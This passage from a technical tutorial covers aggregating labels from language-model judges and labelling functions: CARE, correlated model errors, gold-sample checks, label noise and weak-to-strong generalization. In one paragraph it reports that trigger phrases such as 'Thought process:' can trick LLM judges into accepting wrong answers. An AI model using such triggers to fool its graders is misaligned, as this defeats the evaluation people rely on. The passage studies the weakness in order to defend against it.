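2. Take one judge from each group and average the product of their three scores over all answers. Repeat this for every such trio to fill a three-dimensional table, or tensor.
3. Split the tensor into four terms, one per combination. Each term is the share of answers with that combination multiplied by the three judges' average scores on them.
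4. Decide which two combinations represent good answers, then use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that each answer is good.

Under the method's conditions, only one set of four terms fits, so mixtures are no longer a problem. But step 4 still requires identifying which terms mean "good". Without labelled examples, CARE-Tensor identifies them using the strongest pattern in L, as CARE-SVD does.

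### CARE on 12 datasets

Zhao and colleagues used 11 to 20 openly available language models, each with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, as judges. In six datasets, the judges had to give a numerical score. The table gives the mean absolute error, which is the average distance from the human or other reference score, so lower is better. Scales differ between datasets.

| Dataset | Majority vote | Best of four other methods | CARE-SVD |
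|---|---|---|---|
| ASSET (simplified sentences) | 31.15 | 29.07 | 27.63 |
| FeedbackQA (helpfulness of answers) | 0.822 | 0.793 | 0.730 |
| Review-5K (research papers) | 2.608 | 2.274 | 1.957 |
| Summarize (summaries) | 1.417 | 1.362 | 1.325 |
| UltraFeedback (assistant answers) | 0.851 | 0.680 | 0.623 |
| Yelp (star ratings) | 0.923 | 0.923 | 0.694 |

CARE-SVD has the lowest error on all six datasets. The paper's headline result is a 26.8% reduction in error relative to majority vote on UltraFeedback. Majority vote is a poor way to combine numerical scores, and the reduction on that dataset is 9% relative to a simple average. Compared with the best other method on each dataset, CARE-SVD reduces error by 3% to 25%.

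The other six datasets each have two possible labels. The labels in CivilComments record whether a comment is toxic, and those in the rest record which of two answers or summaries people prefer. The table gives accuracy. The standard label model ignores confounders.

| Dataset | Majority vote | Standard label model | Best of seven other methods | CARE-SVD | CARE-Tensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
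| Chatbot-Arena | 0.517 | 0.543 | 0.551 | 0.580 | 0.564 |
| CivilComments | 0.691 | 0.739 | 0.739 | 0.778 | 0.749 |
| PKU-BETTER | 0.701 | 0.575 | 0.734 | 0.691 | 0.779 |
| PKU-SAFER | 0.698 | 0.570 | 0.735 | 0.690 | 0.731 |
| SHP | 0.626 | 0.619 | 0.644 | 0.543 | 0.695 |
| Summarize | 0.600 | 0.705 | 0.718 | 0.695 | 0.814 |

The two PKU datasets show how much accuracy can be lost by using the wrong label model. On PKU-BETTER, where the task is to pick the better answer overall, the standard label model is right 57.5% of the time, majority vote 70.1%, and Dawid and Skene's method only 55.1%. Shared errors would produce this pattern, although the experiment doesn't isolate the cause. On three of the other datasets the standard label model beats majority vote, so neither is a safe default.

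CARE-Tensor beats majority vote on all six datasets but does slightly worse than an older method, MACE, on PKU-SAFER. CARE-SVD is the best method on Chatbot-Arena and CivilComments, but it does worse than majority vote on both PKU datasets and on SHP, where it is barely better than chance. On Summarize, it does worse than the standard label model.

CARE doesn't need gold labels in principle, but Zhao and colleagues used them to set the penalties. They reserved 15% of each dataset for this and kept the settings that scored best. On a dataset of 5,000 examples, that is 750 gold labels. A team with that many could fit the judges' weights to them directly, as LinkedIn did with its labelling functions. The tests include no such method. A team would also need gold labels to choose between the two variants.

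Zhao and colleagues then added program judges, pieces of code that score an answer. GPT-4o wrote 30 of them. One uses a standard readability formula, and another checks whether names in the question also appear in the answer. On FeedbackQA, Zhao and colleagues started with ten language-model judges and added programs one at a time, each time choosing the one that most reduced the error on labelled examples. CARE's error was lowest with eight programs, at 15.2% below that of majority vote and 11.1% below that of a label model designed for numerical scores.

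Without the programs, CARE beat majority vote on FeedbackQA by 11.2% and that label model by 16.6%. If the two tests are otherwise alike, the programs helped the label model more than they helped CARE. The result with the programs does show that CARE can use crude programs, at least after the unhelpful ones have been filtered out using labelled data.

In another test, the researchers added emojis or fake citations to answers without changing their meaning. CARE's scores moved less than the other methods' scores. The emojis shifted its scores by 0.375 points on a ten-point scale, compared with 0.506 for a simple average.

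In another test, the judges evaluated wrong answers built around trigger phrases such as "Thought process:", which can trick language models into marking an answer correct. Majority vote accepted these 67% of the time, and CARE-Tensor never did. With another trigger, however, CARE-Tensor accepted 50%. All the answers in this test were wrong, so a method that rejected everything would have scored perfectly.

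### Is the strongest shared signal quality?

We can't tell from the scores alone which hidden variable is quality and which is length. CARE assumes that quality has the strongest shared effect on the judges, and Zhao and colleagues tested this assumption in three ways.

One test of CARE added two human raters and two deliberately bad programs, one of which scored answers by length, to the FeedbackQA judges. The strongest pattern gave weights of about 0.34 to each human and 0.10 to the length program. The second pattern gave the length program 0.74 and each human less than 0.08. CARE had therefore separated length from something that people also respond to. But five of the language models had higher weights than the humans on the strongest pattern, labelled "quality", so that pattern may partly reflect preferences that the models share and people don't.

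They next treated each recovered pattern in turn as the quality pattern. The strongest gave the lowest error on all four scoring datasets that had more than one usable pattern. The other two scoring datasets, FeedbackQA and Summarize, had only one, so CARE's gains on them can't come from separating quality from a confounder. The researchers don't report this check for the preference datasets, where CARE-SVD lost to majority vote and the assumption is most in doubt.

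The third test used artificial data in which the assumption was false. Of every 12 judge scores, three depended only on quality, eight only on a confounder, and one on both. As the confounder grew stronger, CARE-SVD's accuracy fell to chance, because the strongest pattern it found now came from the confounder. CARE-Tensor stayed accurate, but the researchers had given it the correct grouping of judges and used labelled examples to identify which combinations meant "good".

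CARE can therefore fail badly if length affects most judges' scores more than quality does. Zhao and colleagues suggest two safeguards. One is to choose the pattern that gives similar weight to many judges, since a confounder often affects only a few. This won't help if nearly all the judges give long answers higher scores. The other is to compare the patterns with a small set of human ratings, which is more reliable because it uses information from outside the judges.

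### How often language models make the same mistakes

Measurements suggest that taking votes from several companies' models gives less independence than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. For 349 openly available models on another set, with more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Among these 349, sharing a developer raised the rate by about 7 percentage points and sharing an architecture by about 8.

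In the same study, 20 models rated how well résumés fit job descriptions, a task closer to ordinary labelling. Their errors, measured against human ratings, correlated at about 0.65 even between models from different companies.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. The correlations between pairs of models were 0.74 to 0.82, while human forecasters typically show 0.1 to 0.3. The gap is large, although the human range comes from earlier research, so the questions may not be comparable, and forecasters also share some error whenever an event surprises everyone.

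Suppose n forecasts have equally large errors and every pair of errors has correlation r. Averaging them reduces random error as much as averaging n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent forecasts. At the three models' average correlation of 0.77, three forecasts are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. If the correlation were 0.2, they would be equivalent to about 2.1.

Some apparent shared mistakes are errors in the answer key. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports 160 questions in a large test that all 37 models studied got wrong. All 37 gave the same answer to one of these questions, and 36 agreed on the answer to each of six others. Flaws in the test caused at least some of this agreement. When every model contradicts a gold label in the same way, the label is worth checking.

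These studies measured models' own answers, not functions that models wrote, so they apply most directly to prompted labelling functions. A team that puts the same question to three models should not count the answers as three independent votes. Asking one model different questions may work better, since Smith and colleagues found that a model's mistakes on different questions were usually only weakly correlated.

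Functions written by the same model are likely to make the same mistakes, so a label model that assumes independent errors will give them too much weight. A team could first combine the votes of all functions from one model into a single vote. This limits the excess weight but loses information if the functions' errors are independent.

If every function comes from the same model, a mistake they all share produces no disagreement, so the team can't detect it from the label matrix. To detect it, they need gold labels or functions from a different kind of source, such as a database.

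## Checking the labels against a small hand-labelled sample

A few hundred hand-labelled examples can show whether the combined labels are good enough to train on, which classes and groups have the wrong labels, and which labelling functions cause the errors. The label model's soft labels can't show this, even when they have high confidence.

### Why the label model's confidence is not enough

A label model learns from the labelling functions' votes, usually without true labels, so errors the functions share can lead it to assign high confidence to wrong labels. *Curating Naturally Adversarial Datasets for Learning-Enabled Medical Cyber-Physical Systems* (2023) reports that confidence scores from weak supervision are typically too high, and recommends using them with caution or ignoring them.

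A team that still wants the benefit of soft labels can measure their calibration. Soft labels are calibrated if 70% of the replies with a 70% probability of refusal really are refusals, and the same holds for every other probability. With q for the probability that the soft label gives to class k, and Y for the true label, this means

P(Y = k | q = p) = p for every p.

*On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (2026) studies calibration in methods such as Dawid and Skene's. The simplest version of the calibration error is the average absolute gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Calibrated labels can still be useless. If 5% of replies are refusals, giving every reply a 5% probability of being a refusal is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish refusals from other replies.

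Majority votes are a poor substitute for gold labels in this check. Suppose the end model gives some replies a 90% probability of being refusals, and 90% of them are refusals. A majority vote that is right 90.2% of the time on each class would label only 82% of them refusals, so the end model would wrongly look overconfident. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) proves that checking more examples doesn't remove this kind of gap, at least when the votes depend only on the true label.

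### Drawing and labelling the sample

1. Draw examples at random from the full set, leaving out any that people read while writing the functions. Count examples with no votes separately, since they have no combined label to check.
2. Hide the votes and the combined labels, then have someone label each example using the written definition. People who can see the existing label are likely to agree with it on borderline replies.
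3. Have a second person label some of the same examples. If the two often disagree, some of the apparent errors come from an unclear definition.
4. Compare the gold labels with the combined ones overall, by class, by confidence band and by which functions voted.

Suppose the refusal team checks 400 of its 10,000 replies, all of which have combined labels, and 340 labels are right. The accuracy is 85%, and the 95% margin of error is

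1.96 × √(0.85 × 0.15 / 400) = 0.035,

or 3.5 percentage points. Halving the margin would take 1,600 gold labels. The size of the full dataset makes almost no difference.

The result looks worse when the team separates the classes. Suppose that only 5% of replies are refusals, so the sample contains 20:

| | Combined label: refusal | Combined label: not refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 20 refusals | 16 | 4 |
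| 380 other replies | 56 | 324 |

Only 16 of the 72 "refusal" labels are right, a precision of 22%. Labelling every reply "not refusal" would have given 95% accuracy while finding no refusals. One class also dominates in Zhang and colleagues' contracts task, so they avoided this problem by reporting macro-averaged F1, the average of each class's F1 score.

Recall is 16 out of 20, or 80%, but its margin of error is about 18 points. The formula for that margin is also unreliable for such small counts. Wilson's interval handles them better and runs from 58% to 92%. *Reliable Programmatic Weak Supervision with Confidence Intervals for Label Probabilities* (2025) uses the same interval in a method that gives a range for label probabilities instead of a single figure.

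The confidence bands might look like this:

| Probability of refusal | Replies | Average probability | Actual refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | 304 | 3% | 0 (0%) |
| 10% to 50% | 24 | 30% | 4 (17%) |
| 50% to 90% | 40 | 75% | 4 (10%) |
| Over 90% | 32 | 93% | 12 (38%) |

The probabilities add up to about 76 refusals, but there are only 20. The calibration error, weighted by the number of replies in each band, is 14 points. One possible cause is that the label model assumed equally common classes. Correcting for this divides the odds of a refusal by 19, which turns 93% into 41% and 75% into 14%, close to the observed rates. It also turns 30% into 2%, far below the observed 17%, so the class balance can't be the only problem.

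### Sampling by stratum

If the team samples replies at random, most of the ones it labels will be ordinary. It can instead divide the replies into strata, groups that it samples at different rates. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (Webber, 2012) describes this approach for document search, where people need to know how many relevant documents a search missed.

The obvious design is to check 200 replies labelled "refusal" and 200 labelled "not refusal". In this example it would leave recall uncertain by about 20 points, slightly worse than random sampling, because only two or three missed refusals would turn up. It works better to split the "not refusal" replies by their soft labels and sample the doubtful ones heavily:

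| Probability of refusal | Replies | Checked | Refusals found | Replies per check | Estimated refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 50% | 1,800 | 100 | 22 | 18 | 396 |
| 10% to 50% | 600 | 100 | 16 | 6 | 96 |
| Under 10% | 7,600 | 200 | 0 | 38 | 0 |

The team then has to reweight the results, because it checked a larger share of some strata than others. Each checked reply counts as the number of replies in its stratum divided by the number checked there. Recall is therefore 396 / (396 + 96), or 80%, with a margin of about 9 points instead of 18. Accuracy is (22 × 18 + 84 × 6 + 200 × 38) / 10,000, or 85%, compared with 306 / 400, or 76.5%, without reweighting.

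The 9-point margin is correct only if the last stratum contains no refusals. Webber warns that finding none in a small sample can give a misleading impression of perfect recall. When a sample of n contains no cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n. Here that is 1.5%, or 114 missed refusals, which would lower recall to 65%. If the team checked 400 more replies from this stratum and still found no refusals, recall could be as low as 75%.

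### What can be bounded without gold labels

Disagreement alone limits how accurate two functions can both be. If they give opposite labels to 26% of replies, one of them is wrong each time, so their error rates must add up to at least 26%. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges*, uses this logic to build an alarm that goes off only when at least one judge must fall short of a required accuracy. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (2025) applies such alarms to 25 comparisons of language-model answers. The disagreements showed that two graders could not both be more than 46% accurate on all three possible verdicts. These alarms cannot detect errors when the judges agree on the wrong answer.

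Maia Polo, Maity and colleagues (2023), in *Weak Supervision Performance Evaluation via Partial Identification*, calculate bounds on the end model's accuracy. Suppose 100 replies have the same votes, and the label model estimates that 70 are refusals, but nobody knows which 70. The end model calls 60 of the replies refusals. At best, all 60 are refusals, and the end model is right on 90 replies. At worst, only 30 of the 60 are refusals, and the end model is right on only those 30. The method calculates both cases for every combination of votes and averages the results.

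The table gives the bounds and the true accuracy for tasks with more than two classes, using two different label models.

| Task | Snorkel: bounds | Snorkel: true | FlyingSquid: bounds | FlyingSquid: true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (AG News) | 42–90% | 76% | 12–61% | 76% |
| Question types (TREC) | 31–70% | 47% | 7–29% | 27% |
| Relations between words (SemEval) | 36–70% | 56% | 12–14% | 32% |
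| Chemicals and proteins (ChemProt) | 37–73% | 49% | 5–23% | 46% |

Snorkel's bounds contain the true accuracy every time but are 34 to 48 points wide, whereas 400 gold labels give a range of about 7 to 10 points. FlyingSquid's bounds miss the true accuracy on three of the four tasks. The method relies on the label model's estimates, and Maia Polo and colleagues prove only that small errors in those estimates cause proportionately small errors in the bounds. A better label model doesn't necessarily narrow the bounds. When the researchers used true labels to estimate how votes relate to classes, the bounds for news topics were still 46% and 95%.

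The bounds are narrow when the votes almost determine the label, as on YouTube spam and on detecting commercials in video, and can then help a team choose between end models. On commercials, choosing by the bounds gave an F1 of 0.96, against 0.91 when choosing with 100 gold labels. On YouTube spam, the gold labels did slightly better. These tests still used true labels to set the class balance.

### Errors concentrated in one group

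Average accuracy can be acceptable even when most labels in one group of examples are wrong. Shin, Cromp and colleagues (2023) tested this on six datasets in *Mitigating Source Bias for Fairer Weak Supervision*. They combined the votes with Snorkel, trained a simple classifier on the result, and compared it with the same kind of classifier trained on true labels. One of their measures was the parity gap, the difference between two groups in how often the classifier gives the positive label.

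On CivilComments, the toxic-comment dataset, the groups were comments about Black people and all other comments. Training on weak labels instead of true ones lowered accuracy only from 89.3% to 85.4%, but widened the parity gap from 8 points to 56. Some gap is legitimate, since 32% of comments about Black people and 11% of the rest are toxic according to the true labels, but that 21-point difference is far too small to explain a gap of 56 points.

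The main source of the parity gap was a function that votes "toxic" whenever a comment contains a word from a list that includes "black", "white", "racist" and "american". It was 84.7% accurate and had the highest F1 of the seven functions, so a filter based on either score could easily have kept it. Its parity gap was 63 points, while no other function's exceeded 6.

Simple hand-written rules seem riskier than functions that use existing models. Weak labels widened the gap by 26 to 48 points on the three datasets where every function was a hand-written rule. The gap changed by 7 points or less on the three where some or all of the functions used existing models.

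Shin and colleagues also tested a repair that uses the triplet method to estimate each function's accuracy separately for the two groups. If a function is much less accurate on one group, the repair replaces its vote on each example from that group with its vote on a similar example from the other group. On a bank's marketing data, the simplest version raised accuracy from 67% to 88% and cut the gap between the groups from 54 points to 11. On CivilComments, the repair cut the gap to 5 points or less, but F1 fell from 0.22 to 0.07 or lower because the classifier found hardly any toxic comments. On census data, one version widened the gap from 48 points to 89. A team should therefore check any such repair on gold labels from both groups.

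Confidence scores can also mislead a team about which labels to check. *Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (2025) describes an extreme case in which a model is confident but always wrong on one group of examples, and unsure but always right on another. A team that sends only uncertain examples to experts would check the correct labels and miss the wrong ones. To fix this, the paper corrects the confidence scores separately for each group, using a small set of expert labels.

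For refusals, the team might group replies by language, topic and length. If 5% of replies are in Spanish, a random sample of 400 contains only about 20 of them, so the team should sample Spanish replies as a separate stratum.

### Tracing a bad label to a function

The team can start by listing the votes behind each label that disagrees with the gold sample. If the length rule voted "refusal" on 45 of the 56 false alarms, it is the first function to examine. It may not be the cause, though, since a function that votes often will appear often among the errors.

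A better test is to remove one function, refit the label model and compare the labels. The refit is needed because the other functions' weights depend partly on the removed one. Suppose removing the length rule changes 30 of the 400 checked labels, 22 from wrong to right and 8 from right to wrong. If removing the rule made no difference to accuracy on average, a split at least this uneven would occur less than 2% of the time. The 8 labels that became wrong show where the rule was helping, so rewriting it may be better than deleting it. Functions that are near-copies of each other have to be removed together, because otherwise the remaining one still casts almost the same votes. After making changes, the team needs fresh gold labels to measure the final accuracy.

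Influence methods trace the end model's mistakes without retraining it for every possible change. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Programmatic Weak Supervision via Source-aware Influence Function*, split the end model's training penalty into one part for each combination of example i, function j and class c. They then estimate how giving a part slightly more weight would change the penalty on a test example:

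influence = −∇ℓ(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(i, j, c).

The two gradients (∇) measure how each penalty changes as the model's parameters change. H contains the second derivatives of the whole training penalty. A positive score means that a part is harmful, and the sum of a labelling function's scores is an estimate of its total effect.

In one test, the end model mistook a photograph of a dog for a golf club. The most influential training image was the same wrongly labelled image of a dog under both Dawid and Skene's label model and Snorkel's. But the most influential labelling function was a classifier trained on paintings under Dawid and Skene's model and one trained on clip art under Snorkel's. The choice of label model therefore affects which function a team should fix.

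Across 13 datasets, Zhang and colleagues used influence scores to rank individual votes by how likely they were to be wrong. Average precision, which is 1 when every wrong vote ranks above every right one, was 0.88 with majority vote and 0.76 with Snorkel, using the best version of the method for each. Comparing each vote with the labels of similar gold examples gave 0.64. Influence scores also need gold labels, because the method calculates them on a labelled validation set. The removal test is simpler for a set of ten functions, but with hundreds of functions, influence scores can narrow down which ones to check.

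### Warning signs

| Warning sign | What it suggests | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| Two people often disagree on the gold labels | Unclear definition | The examples they disagree on |
| Soft labels add up to far more refusals than the sample contains | Wrong class balance | Labels after refitting with the sample's balance |
| Labels with over 90% confidence are often wrong | Shared errors or wrong class balance | Functions that voted together on those examples |
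| Accuracy is high but precision or recall is low for a rare class | The common class dominates the average | A larger sample, stratified by soft label |
| Errors cluster in one language or topic | A function that responds to the group instead of the label | Each function's accuracy within that group |
| All the functions agree but the gold label differs | A shared blind spot or a wrong gold label | The example itself, then functions from a different source |
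| Removing a function corrects more labels than it spoils | A harmful function or a badly estimated weight | The changed labels, then a fresh gold sample |

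## Training a classifier on the combined labels

After checking and repairing the labels, the team trains the end model on them. The end model labels the replies that get no votes and can correct some of the functions' mistakes.

In *Characterizing the Impacts of Semi-supervised Learning for Programmatic Weak Supervision*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) measured how much semi-supervised learning adds. They used Snorkel's labels to train RoBERTa, a language model already trained on a large amount of ordinary text.

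| Task | Examples with a label | Accuracy of those labels | Accuracy of end model on all test examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 87.6% | 74.4% | 87.4% |
| Yelp reviews | 82.8% | 75.4% | 92.5% |
| YouTube spam | 87.7% | 87.0% | 94.8% |
| News topics (AG News) | 69.1% | 82.5% | 86.7% |
| Question types (TREC) | 95.1% | 60.0% | 64.6% |
| Chemicals and proteins (ChemProt) | 85.6% | 58.0% | 57.2% |

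On five of the six tasks, the end model is more accurate than the labels it learned from. On the sixth, ChemProt, the two are about equally accurate, but the model also labels the 14% of examples that the functions don't cover. The researchers used gold labels to choose the training settings, so a team without gold labels should expect smaller gains.

### The loss for a soft label

During training, the end model gives each reply a probability p of being a refusal. If the reply is known to be a refusal, the usual penalty, or loss, is −ln p. For a soft label q, Ratner and colleagues split the loss between the two possible labels, as with the Canberra reply:

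loss = −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p).

If the soft label is 0.8 and the model's current probability is 0.6, the loss is −0.8 ln 0.6 − 0.2 ln 0.4 = 0.409 + 0.183 = 0.592. A hard label rounds 0.8 up to 1, which gives different losses:

| Model's probability of a refusal | Loss with soft label 0.8 | Loss with hard label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.592 | 0.511 |
| 0.80 | 0.500 | 0.223 |
| 0.99 | 0.929 | 0.010 |

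With a soft label of 0.8, the loss is lowest when the model's probability p is also 0.8, whereas with a hard label of 1 it keeps falling as p approaches 1. The hard label also has more influence on training when p is 0.6, because the gradient of its loss with respect to the model's log-odds has size 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, against 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 for the soft label. Training on a soft label of 0.5 differs from leaving the example out, because it pulls p towards 0.5.

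Soft labels work better when the label model's probabilities are roughly right. If shared errors have pushed the probabilities close to 0 or 1, soft labels are nearly the same as hard ones and give little protection against those errors. Hard labels work with any training program and make sense when the probabilities mean little, as with majority vote, where two votes to one gives 0.67 however accurate the functions are. The gold sample from the previous step can show which case applies.

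### Random and systematic errors

How well an end model can correct wrong labels depends on whether the errors follow a pattern. *Handling Realistic Label Noise in BERT Text Classification* (2023) distinguishes errors unrelated to an example's content from errors that depend on it, and notes that weak supervision tends to produce the second kind.

Suppose that 200 of the 10,000 replies are refusals that explain politely and at length why the assistant would rather not help. If 30% of refusals get the wrong label at random, about 140 of the 200 still have the right one, and the end model can learn that such replies are refusals. With ten times as much data, about 1,400 of 2,000 labels are right, so the pattern is even clearer.

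With the team's actual functions, the phrase list misses these replies and the length rule votes "not refusal". If the older classifier doesn't outvote it, all 200 labels are wrong. Ten times as much data would produce 2,000 wrong labels and make the end model more confident in the mistake. The same happens if no function votes and the team labels every uncovered reply "not refusal". Leaving these replies out of the training set would be safer, since the end model might then recognise them because they resemble other refusals.

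In *Is BERT Robust to Label Noise?*, Zhu, Hedderich and colleagues (2022) measured how both kinds of error affect BERT, an older relative of RoBERTa. They first replaced 70% of the labels on English news articles with random wrong ones, and accuracy fell by only about 10%. The small drop makes sense because the right label was still the most common. There were four topics, so an article kept its right label 30% of the time and got each wrong one about 23% of the time.

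Another experiment used news in Hausa, a West African language, with labels from keyword rules such as a list of African countries and capitals for the topic "Africa". About 50% of these labels were wrong, and accuracy was up to 35% lower than with clean labels. The comparison with English isn't entirely fair, because the English set has 108,000 training examples and the Hausa set about 2,000.

The training losses suggest why the keyword errors did more harm. When labels were replaced at random, the wrong labels had much higher losses than the right ones, so BERT had not yet learned them when training stopped. When keyword rules assigned the labels, the losses overlapped much more, which suggests that BERT was learning the wrong labels about as fast as the right ones. Four methods designed to handle wrong labels improved accuracy by less than 1.5% on the keyword-labelled sets.

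*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) reports a more controlled comparison, which kept the science questions and the share of wrong labels the same. In one version, the labels came from a classifier that used only some of the features available to the new model. The new model could therefore reproduce the classifier's mistakes exactly, and it was barely more accurate than the labels. When the researchers instead flipped correct labels at random, the new model was much more accurate than its labels.

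Random errors also become harmful when there are enough of them. *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (2022) reports a tipping point beyond which accuracy collapses. With two equally common classes, this should be near 50% wrong labels, since above that rate wrong labels outnumber correct ones. Errors that depend on the example's features reduce accuracy substantially at much lower error rates.

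### When a student outdoes its teacher

Researchers often call the source of the labels the teacher and the model trained on them the student. The 2016 theorem doesn't explain how a student can improve on its teacher, but Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove that it can happen under these conditions:

- Within each class, fewer than half of the teacher's labels are wrong.
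- Examples with wrong labels have many neighbours with right ones. Neighbours are similar examples, such as paraphrases of the same text.
- The student usually gives neighbours the same label.
- The student agrees with most of the teacher's labels.

A student that meets these conditions can't easily copy the teacher's mistakes. To repeat a wrong label, it would have to give the same wrong label to neighbouring examples whose training labels are right, which would increase its loss.

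The theorem puts a limit on the student's error. For one class, let α be the share of the teacher's labels that are wrong and d the share on which the student disagrees with the teacher. If the student always gives neighbours the same label, and d is not too large, its error is at most

d + α(1 − 1.5c).

c measures how well the correctly and wrongly labelled examples are connected. If c is 0.8, a group containing half of the correctly labelled examples must have more than 40% of the wrongly labelled ones as neighbours. The theorem requires this only for groups that the student's possible mistakes can produce and that are above a minimum size. With α and d both at 20%, the limit is 16% when c is 0.8, so the student must be more accurate than its teacher. When c is 0, the limit is 40%, because the student might keep all of the teacher's mistakes and disagree only where the teacher is right.

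A similar theorem covers examples on which the teacher abstains, provided they have enough neighbours among the labelled examples and those neighbours have right and wrong labels in roughly the usual proportions. Earlier guarantees were too loose to show either effect. When 10% of the labels are wrong, Fu and colleagues' bound for FlyingSquid allows an error of 36% on the labelled examples and counts every other example as a mistake.

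Lang and colleagues tested the theory on film reviews. Their teacher labels a review positive if it contains "incredible" more often than "horrible", negative if the reverse is true, and otherwise abstains. A student that only counts words can match this teacher perfectly by giving weight to those two words and ignoring the rest, so it learns nothing about other reviews. The researchers instead trained a simple classifier on numerical representations of meaning from an existing language model. The student's errors are the worst of five runs:

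| True label | Teacher's error where it votes | Student's error on the same reviews | Student's error where the teacher abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 11% | 4% | 16% |
| Positive | 33% | 35% | 29% |

The student corrected more than half of the mistakes on negative reviews but made no net improvement on positive ones. The theory predicted this difference, because c was 0.85 for negative reviews and only 0.50 for positive ones. The test covers only one task. Measuring c also required true labels and an approximate search, so a team can't easily use c to predict whether its own end model will correct errors.

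The theory does help explain what happens to the polite refusals. If the functions mislabel only a few of them, the end model may correct the mistakes, because the neighbouring refusals are labelled correctly. But the end model will probably copy a mistake that the functions make on every long, polite refusal, since most of the nearest neighbours then have the same wrong label.

### OpenAI's weak-to-strong experiments

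Burns and colleagues were interested in a future problem: how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. As a stand-in, they trained a small model on gold labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels. They measured success by the share of the performance gap recovered:

(student − teacher) / (the same student trained on gold labels − teacher).

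In one image test, the teacher model was 56.6% accurate. The student model was 64.2% accurate when trained on the teacher's labels and 74.9% when trained on gold labels. The student trained on the teacher's labels therefore closed 7.6 of the 18.3 percentage points between the teacher and the gold-trained student, or about 42% of the gap.

On 22 language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. Results were worse on chess puzzles when the teacher was very small, and students recovered only about 10% when learning which of two assistant answers people prefer. With the smallest teacher and largest student, typical recovery on language tasks rose from about 25% to nearly 80% when the loss included an extra term that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions, even where they contradict the teacher.

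The students copied some of their teachers' errors. When the student was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the training data. In the most extreme test, the researchers included the teacher's answer in each question, so the student could easily copy it. Recovery fell from around 20% to 0.2%, and reached only about 5% even with the extra loss term.

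Later theory has clarified when this works, though mostly for models much simpler than language models:

- Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, find that a student with plenty of data corrects its teacher's labels early in training, and that further training can undo the improvement. This matches the rise and fall that OpenAI saw.
- *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) shows that the student doesn't have to be larger than its teacher. In linear regression, a student of equal capacity can do better because a limited number of examples leaves it unable to reproduce the teacher exactly.
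- Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, find that in a simple network the student's error can shrink as the square of the teacher's, so a teacher with a tenth of the error can produce a student with a hundredth. For other targets and stopping times, the student may not improve on the teacher at all.

The first two results suggest that more training, or more weakly labelled data, can make the end model worse by letting it copy the labelling functions more closely.

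### Dropping doubtful labels

A team can also remove the examples whose labels are most likely to be wrong, which leaves a smaller but cleaner training set. Lang, Vijayaraghavan and Sontag prove a bound for the case where errors are unrelated to the features the end model uses (*Training Subset Selection for Weak Supervision*, 2022). By that bound, dropping 40% of the examples is worthwhile if it cuts the share of wrong labels from 20% to below about 11% and the class balance stays the same.

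The obvious method is to drop the examples on which the label model is least confident. Lang and colleagues instead compare each label with its neighbours' labels:

1. Use a pretrained language model to represent each labelled example as a list of numbers, and find its 20 nearest neighbours.
2. Count the neighbours with a different label, giving closer ones more weight.
3. Compare the count with what would be expected if labels were assigned at random, measured in standard deviations.
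4. Rank the examples and keep those with the fewest disagreements relative to expectation.

For example, if 30% of replies have the label "refusal", about 14 of a refusal's 20 neighbours would have a different label by chance. If only four do, and all 20 are equally close, the score is (4 − 14)/2.05, or −4.9, so the label is probably right.

The researchers tried this with seven text tasks, five label models and two end models. Accuracy improved in 61 of the 70 combinations. The average gain across all 70 was 3.65 points, and the largest was 19 points. The researchers used gold labels to choose what share of the examples to keep, but 100 gold labels were enough. With majority vote as the label model, the average gain was about 3 points whether they used 100 gold labels or the full validation sets. Without gold labels, keeping 60% of the examples was the best default, with a median gain of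 1.7 points.

The choice of language model for finding neighbours also affects accuracy. On film reviews, a BERT classifier trained on majority-vote labels was 78.3% accurate when trained on all the data and 81.9% accurate when trained on examples selected using ordinary BERT. Accuracy reached 87.2% when the BERT used for selection had first been trained to recognise sentiment on a different set of gold labels.

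Burns and colleagues had less success with filtering. Keeping only the teacher's most confident labels helped when the labels were very poor, at around 60% accuracy, but not at 70% to 80%. One possible reason is that they kept only 5% to 20% of the examples in each class, while Lang and colleagues got their best results by keeping 60%.

Comparing neighbours can't remove errors that affect a whole cluster. If every long, polite refusal is labelled "not refusal", their labels match and the filter keeps them all. If one were labelled correctly instead, its label would differ from its neighbours' labels, and the filter might drop it.

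The ranking can also change the class balance. If 5% of labels are "refusal", a "refusal" label scores −9.2 when half of its neighbours have the other label, while a "not refusal" label scores only −1.0 when all of its neighbours have the same label. A team that knows the class balance can avoid this by ranking each class separately.

### Uncovered examples and self-training

The simplest way to handle uncovered examples is to leave them out of training. The main alternative is self-training, in which the team trains the end model on the weak labels, uses it to label the uncovered examples, and continues training on those labels too. The end model can also relabel examples that already have weak labels. Relabelling from an example's neighbours, without using the end model, mostly failed in Lang and colleagues' 2022 tests.

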